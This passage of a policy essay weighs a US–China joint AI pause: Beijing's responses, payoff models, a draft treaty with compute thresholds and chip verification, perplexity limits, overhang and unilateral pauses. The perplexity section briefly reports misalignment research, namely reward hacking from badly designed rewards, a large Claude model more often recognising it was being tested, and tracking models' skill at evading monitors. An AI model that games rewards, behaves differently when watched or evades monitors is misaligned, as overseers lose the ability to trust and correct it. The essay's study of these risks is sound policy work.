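These replies object to the proposed terms. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the foreign ministry as responding to the call to hold back China's AI. Three Chinese researchers whom Stan quotes from the Global Times, a state newspaper, did not defend racing either. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both objections would be much weaker if the United States offered equal restraint and left chips out of the offer.

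They would not disappear, though. The commerce ministry treated a company head's personal essay as evidence of American policy. Letting companies make the first request therefore has a hidden drawback, because Chinese officials may read a later offer from Washington in light of what Amodei wrote, even if the government's own terms are better.

A day later, the foreign ministry took a quite different tone. Asked about the calls for a slowdown and how China saw the risks, Guo said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework the day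 before.

The clearest test of Beijing's position came on 8 December, when a Bloomberg reporter described the joint pause that Amodei had just endorsed and asked whether China would agree to slow AI in this way. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had noted the remarks, then called for well-judged regulation, prompt measures against loss of control, true multilateralism and a global framework with broad consensus. The Chinese text is in Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* ("Does China support joint discussion of a mechanism for pausing AI development?", 2026).

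Nearly all of that matches Guo's answer of 15 September, phrase for phrase. Mao was repeating the ministry's standard position, so her answer reveals little about its view of a pause. If the ministry were firmly opposed or keen, it could have said so, but a spokeswoman has good reason not to when the proposal comes from a businessman whose own government rejects it.

In these texts, China's diplomats openly accept that AI could get out of control, which is the danger a pause is meant to prevent. They also want to deal with it at the United Nations, where agreement among many states would be slow and where Trump does not want rules made. If a proposer insisted on its preferred forum, the proposal could fail before anyone discussed a pause. The AI Dialogue might avoid this problem, since China has already agreed to discuss AI risks there with the United States alone.

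### Whether the side that is behind has reason to accept

China has less computing power than the United States. Mills puts its AI capacity at roughly 1% to 4% of America's. If computing power drives progress, and especially if AI starts to automate AI research, the gap in capability could widen quickly. A joint pause would then benefit China by stopping it from falling further behind.

The opposite argument is that a pause would make second place permanent. It appeals to anyone who thinks China is catching up, and some people in China do think so. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators explained the American interest in AI talks by saying that Washington feared China was gaining the upper hand. (This is an example of how a request can make the proposer look weak, even when it asks only for talks.)

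Which argument is right depends on how China expects the gap to change without a pause. The model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to show how much this matters. Take a lead of 0.2, with σ = 0.2 and W = 1 as before, so that a joint pause is worth 0.269 to the laggard. If refusing means a joint race, its payoff from refusing is:

| What the laggard expects the gap to do | Its chance of winning | Payoff from refusing, C = 0 | Payoff from refusing, C = 1 |
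|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 12% | 0.101 | −0.049 |
| Stay the same | 27% | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| Halve | 38% | 0.321 | 0.171 |
| Close completely | 50% | 0.425 | 0.275 |

At C = 0, the laggard thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race safely. It should accept a pause if it expects the gap to stay the same or widen, and refuse if it expects to halve the gap. At C = 1, it fears catastrophe more, and should accept even if it expects to halve the gap. It should refuse only if it expects to draw level, and even then the two options are almost equal.

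The table assumes a pause that neither side can break, and a leader that would not pause alone after a refusal.

The argument about second place also depends on each side freezing where it stands. A pause could instead cap both sides at the level of today's best American models, and China could keep training until it caught up. In the model, a joint pause between equals is worth 0.5 to each side, so the trailing side would gain a lot. The leader would get 0.5 instead of the 0.731 it gets from a pause that preserves its lead. That is still better than the 0.471 it gets from a joint race when C = 1, but the leader should refuse when C = 0, because a joint race is then worth 0.621 to it.

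Under a common ceiling, the United States would still have far more chips than China and could pull ahead again as soon as the pause ended. China might therefore accept a ceiling but also ask for concessions on chips.

### Salib's threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently behind, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The subtitle suggests that the United States would hold back the restrictions if China agreed to slow down along with it.

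Their proposal is about pacing, but the logic applies equally to a pause. It depends on several premises:

1. China would refuse a deal on the terms it now expects.
2. American restrictions could make refusing worse for China than accepting.
3. China believes that the United States would impose them after a refusal.
4. China also believes that the United States would hold them back, or lift them, after an acceptance.

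The table above shows how the threat is supposed to work. A laggard with C = 0 that expects to halve the gap gets 0.321 by refusing and 0.269 by accepting, so it refuses. If restrictions would keep the gap at its current size, the laggard gets only 0.229 by refusing, so it should accept. The threat lowers the payoff from refusing without raising the payoff from accepting, and if it works, the leader never has to carry it out.

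Restricting China's access to chips is the obvious threat for the United States to make, because China has so much less computing power. But the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Each restriction it imposes without asking for anything in return leaves it with less to threaten. It can still offer to lift restrictions, but an American president would find that concession harder to defend at home than a threat.

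Amodei's September plan neglected the fourth premise. He wanted chip controls as part of the slowdown itself, so China would have been short of chips whether or not it cooperated, and the controls gave it no reason to do so. Salib and Goldstein's version is better in this respect, provided the United States states clearly what it will stop doing once China signs.

The main objection to pressure is that it destroys the trust a deal needs. Threatening a rival's economy may make refusal more costly, but it may also convince the rival that the government making the threat would exploit a pause. The rival might then agree under pressure and keep developing AI in secret. Guo's remark about confrontation and the commerce ministry's about hegemony suggest that Beijing would react badly to a threat.

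Some evidence counts against the objection, because pressure and talks have gone on side by side. The commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay in mid-September, and China agreed to the incident channel before the end of the month. The new chip restrictions in November did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting or from agreeing on human involvement in military decisions. But these agreements required very little trust, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new restrictions could test how much strain the improved relationship can bear.

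Good verification would also reduce the need for trust, since a government could inspect the other's data centres rather than rely on its goodwill. But China would still have to trust Washington to keep its side of the bargain on chips after a change of president.

The threat may also weaken over time. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further curbs to push Chinese companies towards making their own chips. If they are right, the United States will have less to withhold in five years than it has now, and using the threat will speed up that loss. China can also restrict trade, as it did in 2025 with exports of rare earths, which many industries need. A failed threat could therefore damage the trade arrangements that both governments spent 2026 negotiating, including a $30 billion mutual tariff reduction in September.

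### If China asked first

If Xi proposed a verified joint pause, Washington would be more likely to refuse than to accept, on the evidence of 2026. Xi has called for AI to remain "under human control", which is far less than a pause, and even then Trump opposed global rules in Shenzhen.

American officials could also dismiss the offer as a trick, much as Chinese researchers dismissed Amodei's, because a country that is behind wants the leader to stop whether or not it intends to stop itself. The comparison is fairly exact if the Chinese offer comes with unwelcome terms. Few people in Washington would see a Chinese plan as a request for joint restraint if it also asked Taiwan to stop selling chips to American companies.

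In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader accepts a pause that preserves its lead more readily than the laggard does, which is the reverse of how the two presidents have talked. Trump's expectations may explain the difference. In the model, the leader should refuse a pause if it expects its advantage to double and considers a catastrophe no worse than losing safely, because a joint race is then worth 0.749 to it and a joint pause only 0.731. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which fits this reasoning. His reluctance would also fit a belief that AI's benefits are too large to delay, or that China would cheat.

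Expectations about the gap therefore tend to give the two sides opposite incentives. If both think that America's lead will grow, China has more reason to pause and America has less. The reverse is true if both think it will shrink. Fear of losing control could make both accept a pause at once. At C = 1, a leader that expects to double its advantage gets 0.599 from a joint race and should prefer the pause by a wide margin.

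### How likely acceptance is

Few people have published dated estimates of the chance of a joint pause. On 6 December, Amodei called it "very low" but gave no number and did not explain how he reached that estimate. In June, Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of any slowdown at zero. Neither forecast how Beijing would respond to an American offer.

An American president deciding whether to propose a pause needs to know how likely Beijing is to accept if asked. Amodei's estimate covers the whole chain of events, in which Washington asks, Beijing accepts, and both keep to the pause. If, purely for illustration, there were a 5% chance that Washington asks and a 20% chance that Beijing then accepts, the chance of an agreed pause would be only 1%. But the president should use the 20%, which is well above the 2.5% needed to break even in the earlier example.

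The events of 2026 are decent evidence that Washington will not ask Beijing for a joint pause soon. They are much weaker evidence of how Beijing would reply, since it has so far attacked a company's plan that included chip controls and given stock answers to questions about slowing down. A US administration that did ask would presumably be more worried about AI than this one and might offer better terms, so China's reply could be quite different from its reply to the company.

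An American official could use the AI Dialogue to ask privately what conditions China would attach to a pause. A refusal would embarrass nobody and would be the first direct evidence of how Beijing would respond.

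## What an accepted pause would have to contain

If Beijing accepted an American request for a joint pause, the two governments would have to agree on what each may still build and how the other can check. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their pause would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and his colleagues think could take decades. A shorter pause might need fewer rules but would face most of the same problems.

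### What the draft agreement bans

The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and sets different rules for runs of different sizes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance notice, approved methods, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
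| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit was low even in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a larger successor. The agreement's technical body could exempt harmless work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

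Scher and his colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft limits computing power instead, but a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. The conference paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research into more capable general AI, although Scher and his colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

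An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. By default, members would not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then try to disrupt the project. These measures give other countries a strong reason to join, but they could also lead to a confrontation between the two powers and a third country.

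The draft sets no end date for the pause. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and his colleagues concede that, besides hurting industry and reducing America's lead, a pause would deprive the world of useful AI, and that an authoritarian government could abuse some of the monitoring powers.

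The draft's rules are mainly about training, but it warns that once AI can do much of AI research itself, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a pause agreed now would also need rules about what today's models may work on.

### Finding hidden chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. According to the draft agreement, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that this requires. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. For existing ones, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites and register the chips. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

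Scher and his colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. The table extends their figure to larger hidden sites and adds their view of how hard each would be to find:

| H100s at the site | Finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
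| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in under two weeks but would need three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures the company disclosed in December. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same site only four months. These are minimum times, because a secret project would also need chips for experiments.

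The longer a cheat has to work in secret, the more likely it is to get caught. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of finding the site, they would have a 98% chance of finding it within three years, but only 34% within four months. Better training methods would therefore help a cheat by reducing both the number of chips it needs and the time it has to stay hidden.

The work would be even harder to find if it were split among many small sites. The draft forbids owners from linking small groups of chips to evade the rules, but it leaves groups of 16 or fewer unmonitored and acknowledges that someone could assemble a secret cluster from unmonitored chips.

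### What inspectors can check

Inspectors need to know what declared sites are doing as well as whether undeclared ones exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for checking projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Security features inside the chips could log their work. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data that passes. Sensors could measure power use, and inspectors could rerun part of the declared work to see whether that work accounts for the total power used. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

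Governments would need little preparation to start using the methods that rely on people. It is unclear how well those methods would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could eventually give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until engineers make substantial progress. The draft agreement allows two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that would resist secret cheating by a state.

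Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can fill much of the gap in the meantime. An inspector who cannot tell what a chip is computing can at least see whether it is on. As a last resort, the draft agreement requires owners to switch off a site's chips if inspectors cannot verify how they are used. Compliance is simple to check, but the rule could shut down the existing AI services that a pause is supposed to leave alone.

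Better algorithms are much harder to detect than chips, because a researcher can work one out on paper and test it on a small computer. Scher and his colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, and inspectors who look for unfamiliar methods in the code of permitted training runs. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It will become less feasible as AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would then involve fewer people who might reveal it.

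### How cheating lowers the value of a pause

In the earlier illustration, a joint pause was worth 70 to the proposer if both sides kept it and 20 if the other side cheated, while carrying on was worth 40. That assumed the proposer never found out. Suppose instead that inspectors may catch a cheat early, and that the proposer then resumes development with a payoff of 38, having lost a little time. If c is the chance that the rival cheats and d the chance that inspectors catch it in time, the pause is worth

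(1 − c) × 70 + c × [38d + 20(1 − d)]

| Chance of cheating | No detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.0 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 53.6 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 40.0 | 45.4 | 49.7 |

At a 60% chance of cheating, a 50% chance of detecting it is enough to make the pause worth more than carrying on. Deterrence is worth more than detection alone, though. At a 40% chance of cheating, raising the chance of detection from zero to 90% adds 6.5 to the pause's value, while halving the chance of cheating adds 10.

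A rival that would gain g by cheating undetected and lose l if caught should comply when the chance of detection, d, is above g ÷ (g + l). If it would gain 10 and lose 20, any chance above one in three is enough. If it expected a secret lead in superintelligence to be worth 180 and the loss were still 20, the chance would have to be above 90%.

Several imperfect methods might come close to that in combination. Three independent methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But the methods may fail at the same time, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

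### Dean Ball's five questions

In March 2026 Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, listed five questions for people who want a pause. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted them in *A bilateral AI pause?*

Ball asks what measure would show that a US–China pause had achieved its goal, who would decide, and what would happen if the two disagreed. Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the limits stay in place if either country objects to lifting them. This is cautious, but it lets a country that benefits from the pause prolong it indefinitely, and the other could respond only by withdrawing. A fixed term that both had to renew would instead let either country end the pause by declining. The two governments could set a term of, say, two years and appoint a joint panel to judge progress against tests agreed at the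 start. But nobody yet has a test that would show superintelligence to be safe, and the draft's "years-long track record" is a matter of judgement.

Chip controls would remove most of the need for America to impose capital controls that stop its investors from paying for chip factories, data centres or laboratories in third countries. Money sent abroad will not produce a frontier model if the signatories track the chips and refuse to sell the equipment for making them. This holds only while chipmaking depends on a few suppliers. China's chip industry is growing, though China would be inside the agreement.

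Ball also asks whether the two governments would have to take away researchers' passports. A government can forbid certain work without forbidding travel, and the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Researchers who emigrated would need computing power, which the signatories would try to deny to their new employers, but they would still take their knowledge with them. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten reviewed, Nora Belrose predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would join laboratories in countries outside a pause, and pointed out that they could do so remotely. The draft's ban on research would therefore have to cover remote work for foreign laboratories, which is hard to police without watching people closely.

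That makes it harder to dismiss Ball's next question, which is whether a pause would make democracies more like autocracies, where capital controls and travel bans are common. Scher and his colleagues reply in their conference paper that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This is a strong argument against an unrestricted race but a weaker one against pacing, which might reduce the danger with less surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest protections such as limiting inspections to large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

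Finally, Ball asks whether the agreement should be global, or at least include every country that could host large data centres. In the long run it should, because without global enforcement, according to the conference paper's estimate, the next country would probably catch up with a paused US and China within a couple of years. But the two countries could begin without the rest, as long as the main chip suppliers cooperated. Taiwan would not have to sign as a state, since it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

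### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, as an alternative to counting computing power. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

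Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Perplexity reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps improving after models reach the top scores on ordinary tests. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

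Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The measure misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

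| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks like this. Subtler cases would be harder to catch, since a developer may have an honest reason to change how it trains.

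Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's tests of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if a company capped the first stage of training and expanded reinforcement learning.

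Even if nobody cheated, a perplexity limit alone would slow progress rather than pause it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models and found that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

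Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's abilities after training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support starting with a perplexity limit, to which developers could add other limits.

Perplexity also has a disadvantage for a deal between the United States and China, because inspectors need access to the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores also vary with a developer's training data and how it splits text into pieces. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this variation fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. The two governments could then combine limits on computing power, which are easier to check from outside, with tests of the models themselves.

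### The overhang objection

A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips or inventing better methods. Both would pile up during the pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. This unused progress, called an overhang, is one reason Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing and considers it a blunder to halt AI only to resume from a worse position.

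Suppose a pause lasts two years, computing power doubles every six months (as Gan assumes), and methods become three times as efficient each year. When the pause ends, developers have 16 times the computing power and methods nine times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 144-fold increase in computing power. Without the pause, they would have made the same advance in smaller steps and could have found faults in each generation before building the next.

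In this example, the pause delays the advance and makes it more sudden, but AI is at no date more capable than it would have been without one. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the danger of faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They add that the parties may never release the overhang suddenly, because they could keep the limits or lift them gradually. If the parties let training runs grow fourfold every three months, it would take almost a year to use up a 144-fold increase.

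A pause can end gradually only if the agreement lasts until the planned end. If one side withdrew early, both would have reason to use all the methods they had saved. Belrose argued in 2023 that progress in countries outside a pause would also create political pressure to lift it quickly. Unused methods could also leak, or spies could steal them, which would help developers who had never agreed to stop.

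The draft agreement addresses the overhang by banning research and allowing limits on annual chip production. If both measures worked, the overhang would be small. But the research ban is the hardest provision to verify and requires the closest monitoring of individuals. Governments that dropped it to make the deal more acceptable would be left with a larger overhang.

### An extra year or two

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if a slowdown gained an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, developers could use that time to reduce the risk greatly. He argued that the time would be valuable because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", whereas models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He did not calculate how much time a slowdown would gain.

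The conference paper roughly estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a US–China pause perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. The second figure is close to Amodei's, but both date from 2025 and would change with the gaps between countries.

A pause may also delay the danger by less time than the pause lasts. Suppose a two-year pause has a full overhang, so that three months after it ends developers reach the level they would have reached without it. If dangerous systems were one year away when the pause began, they would arrive 12 to 15 months later than otherwise. If they were two years away, the delay would be three months at most, and if they were four years away, there would be none. With no overhang, the delay would be the full two years in every case. The full-overhang case is extreme, because researchers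 would probably find better methods more slowly without large models to test them on.

Companies acting alone have offered much less time. Anthropic has a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next, and it has put off the first stage of training its next generation by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

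Whether even two years would be enough depends on how hard the safety problems are. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Scher and his colleagues think even five years might be too short. Amodei is more hopeful because he expects research on current models to produce useful results quickly. One way to test this would be to set specific safety goals for the first six months of a pause and count how many of them researchers meet.

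## If the request is refused: carry on or pause alone

If China refused a joint pause, the United States would have to carry on or pause alone, and the better choice depends heavily on how far ahead the United States is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

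The real lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger unreleased models, though Chinese developers may be holding models back too. The gap in chips is much wider. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total computing power in late 2025 at ten times China's and growing. Mills's 2026 figure, which puts China's computing power at 1% to 4% of America's, would make it 25 to 100 times. With so few chips, China would struggle to stay only three months behind on its own, so it probably learns a good deal from American work.

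### What a six-month pause would do

The table shows what happens if the United States stops for six months and China does not, both for Raschka's three-month lead and for a nine-month lead that might exist if unreleased models counted. Gaps are in months of normal progress. "Delay" means how much later the world's most capable system, whoever builds it, reaches a given level.

| China's response | Starting from a three-month lead | Starting from a nine-month lead |
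|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full speed | China ends 3 months ahead; delay of 3 months | US ends 3 months ahead; delay of 6 months |
| Drops to half speed | Level; delay of 6 months | US ends 6 months ahead; delay of 6 months |
| Copies at full speed but cannot pass the leader | Level; delay of 6 months | US ends 3 months ahead; delay of 6 months |

In the first case, China draws level after three months and spends the rest of the pause pulling ahead. Only the first three months delay dangerous systems, and the other three change who builds them. If the rival keeps its speed, a unilateral pause cannot delay the frontier by more than the length of the lead.

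A rival that depends on copying the leader catches up more slowly once the leader stops. Gan's follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, which is half speed. At that speed, a three-month lead would last exactly six months, and the United States would then resume level with its rival.

There is some evidence of copying. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a report from 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Lawfare recounts an earlier OpenAI claim that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models, though OpenAI disclosed no evidence. Lawfare adds that if the claim were true, it would be doubtful whether leading Chinese laboratories could build such models from scratch. Neither case shows how fast those laboratories would progress without new models to copy. If copying is their main source of progress, the United States could also slow them by guarding its models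 better, without pausing.

A single company that pauses also has American rivals, which are probably less than three months behind it. The same six-month pause would therefore hurt the company more and delay the frontier less.

### What each argument assumes

| Argument | Size of the lead | Risk | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, because a pause hands the lead to a less careful rival | Short enough for the rival to close | Lower if the present leader wins | Keeps its speed |
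| Carry on, and save the lead for safety work later | Long enough to be useful, and likely to last | Mostly in later systems | Keeps its speed |
| Pause, because rivals who copy will slow too | Short, so that they soon run out of things to copy | Large enough to make delay valuable | Cannot get far alone |
| Pause, because rivals under less pressure will ease off | Any | Rises with haste | Races mainly out of fear of the leader |
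| Pause, because it makes a later joint pause more likely | Long enough to last through the talks | High enough to worry the rival too | Believes the pause is sincere |
| Pause, because racing is worse even against a racing rival | Long enough that a slower leader can still win | Very high, and much of it from the leader's own haste | Need not slow |

The usual case for carrying on is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so the more careful developer should get there first. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* adds that the race has no clear endpoint and that even very short gaps in capability can have long-term consequences. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of racing to explain what happens next. If the winner arrives a year or two early and then does nothing with its lead, its rival catches up and builds the same thing. If the winner runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival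 then runs a 20% risk, the total risk is 28%, and coming first has not reduced the risk from the rival. Supporters of racing therefore need a plan for using the lead, such as making the rival's later system safer or persuading the rival not to build one.

The second argument is that the lead is better saved for later. A leader that pauses today gives up time it could have used just before the most dangerous systems arrive, when each month of safety research might matter more. Even if a pause now also slows rivals who copy the leader, it slows them at a stage when that does less good.

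A lead saved for later can shrink, though. If a three-month lead falls to six weeks before anyone uses it, waiting makes sense only if a month of safety work then is worth at least two months of work now. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, which would also make waiting less attractive than it was in 2023. Even so, he opposes a unilateral pause.

A rival might not slow down if one country paused alone. If China credibly stopped tomorrow, Washington would lose its most common reason for hurrying, but Trump might well keep going. When he refused to slow down in September, his stated reason was that America was well ahead, and a Chinese pause would put it further ahead. Beijing could respond to an American pause in the same way, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would still be competing with each other.

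Whether to pause alone in the hope that the rival will join depends on how much the proposer would lose if the rival didn't. In the earlier illustration, a joint pause was worth 60 points to the proposer, carrying on 40 and pausing alone 30. If the rival would never join otherwise, pausing alone indefinitely is better than carrying on only if it creates more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will join. If the proposer instead pauses briefly, losing 1 point, and then carries on if the rival hasn't joined, the threshold falls to just under 5%.

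Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards is closer to the brief version. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while trying to slow China down. If the United States had a three-month lead and China continued at full speed, the talks would have about three months before the United States fell behind. The two governments took nearly two months to get from agreeing on an AI Dialogue to the month of its first meeting, so a verified pause within three months would be remarkably quick.

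The last argument in the table is the boldest because it doesn't require the rival to do anything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a sufficiently frightened state does pause alone, but "pausing" means developing AI carefully rather than halting, so this is a better argument for slowing down than for stopping. Lawfare makes the related point that two countries have more reason to be cautious and work together when they are level, since racing harder would not restore a safe lead. But a country that pauses alone also loses first place soonest when the race is level.

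### A model that favours racing

A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results, puts numbers on the choice. It compares an America that races China to build AI powerful enough to transform the world with an America that drops out. Extinction is worth 0, and success by an unhurried international project is worth 1. These are its average inputs, with the expected value of each outcome worked out from them:

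| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if all goes well | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| America wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| America drops out and China builds it | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international project builds it | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The model's author was surprised that racing scored slightly higher than dropping out, 0.754 against 0.722. The inputs are the author's guesses, and nobody can estimate the risks precisely enough to rule out the small changes that would reverse this result. The two options tie if America's risk when racing is 16% instead of 10%, or if China's risk without a race is 11% instead of 15%.

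The averages also imply that America wins only about 53% of the races, even though it starts a year ahead. The model first drew the two countries' dates separately from very wide ranges, so the head start counted for little. After a critic pointed this out, the author linked the dates and reported no noticeable change in the results. Racing would still be the better choice if America had more than about a 38% chance of winning.

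A much cruder model, which its maker built in under an hour, gives the opposite answer, that racing destroys about half the expected value of the future. In that model, racing raises America's chance of winning only from 70% to 75%, but cuts the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%. The two models differ mostly in how much safety a country gives up by hurrying.

The first model also includes an option in which America stays out of the race and campaigns for an international project. With a 10% chance of success, this option is worth 0.748, slightly less than racing, and with a 20% chance it is worth 0.774. The author concluded that campaigning was worthwhile at 20% or more, but tried only those two figures. The break-even chance is about 12%.

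One critic, who campaigns for such a project, objected that the model had left out negotiation. America could ask China to join and keep racing until China agreed. A 10% chance of success would then be worth 0.777, and any chance above zero would beat racing without asking, ignoring any downside of the request itself. The 12% threshold arises only because the model assumes that America drops out of the race if China refuses. The critic added that China would have no incentive to cooperate if it knew America would not race even if China did. The author largely accepted the criticism and sketched a version of the model in which the two countries negotiate and either can cheat.

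Dropping out of the race for good is also far more drastic than pausing for six months. The model, which relies on one person's estimates, is evidence against leaving the technology to a riskier rival, but it is much less informative about a short pause that ends if talks fail.

### What companies have done alone

Anthropic once committed to pausing alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead, which is the standard argument for carrying on. Amodei later said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely, but this promise is much looser because it depends on what the company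 believes at the time.

The companies' pauses in 2026 were short:

| Step | What stopped or waited | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on frontier models | Two weeks |
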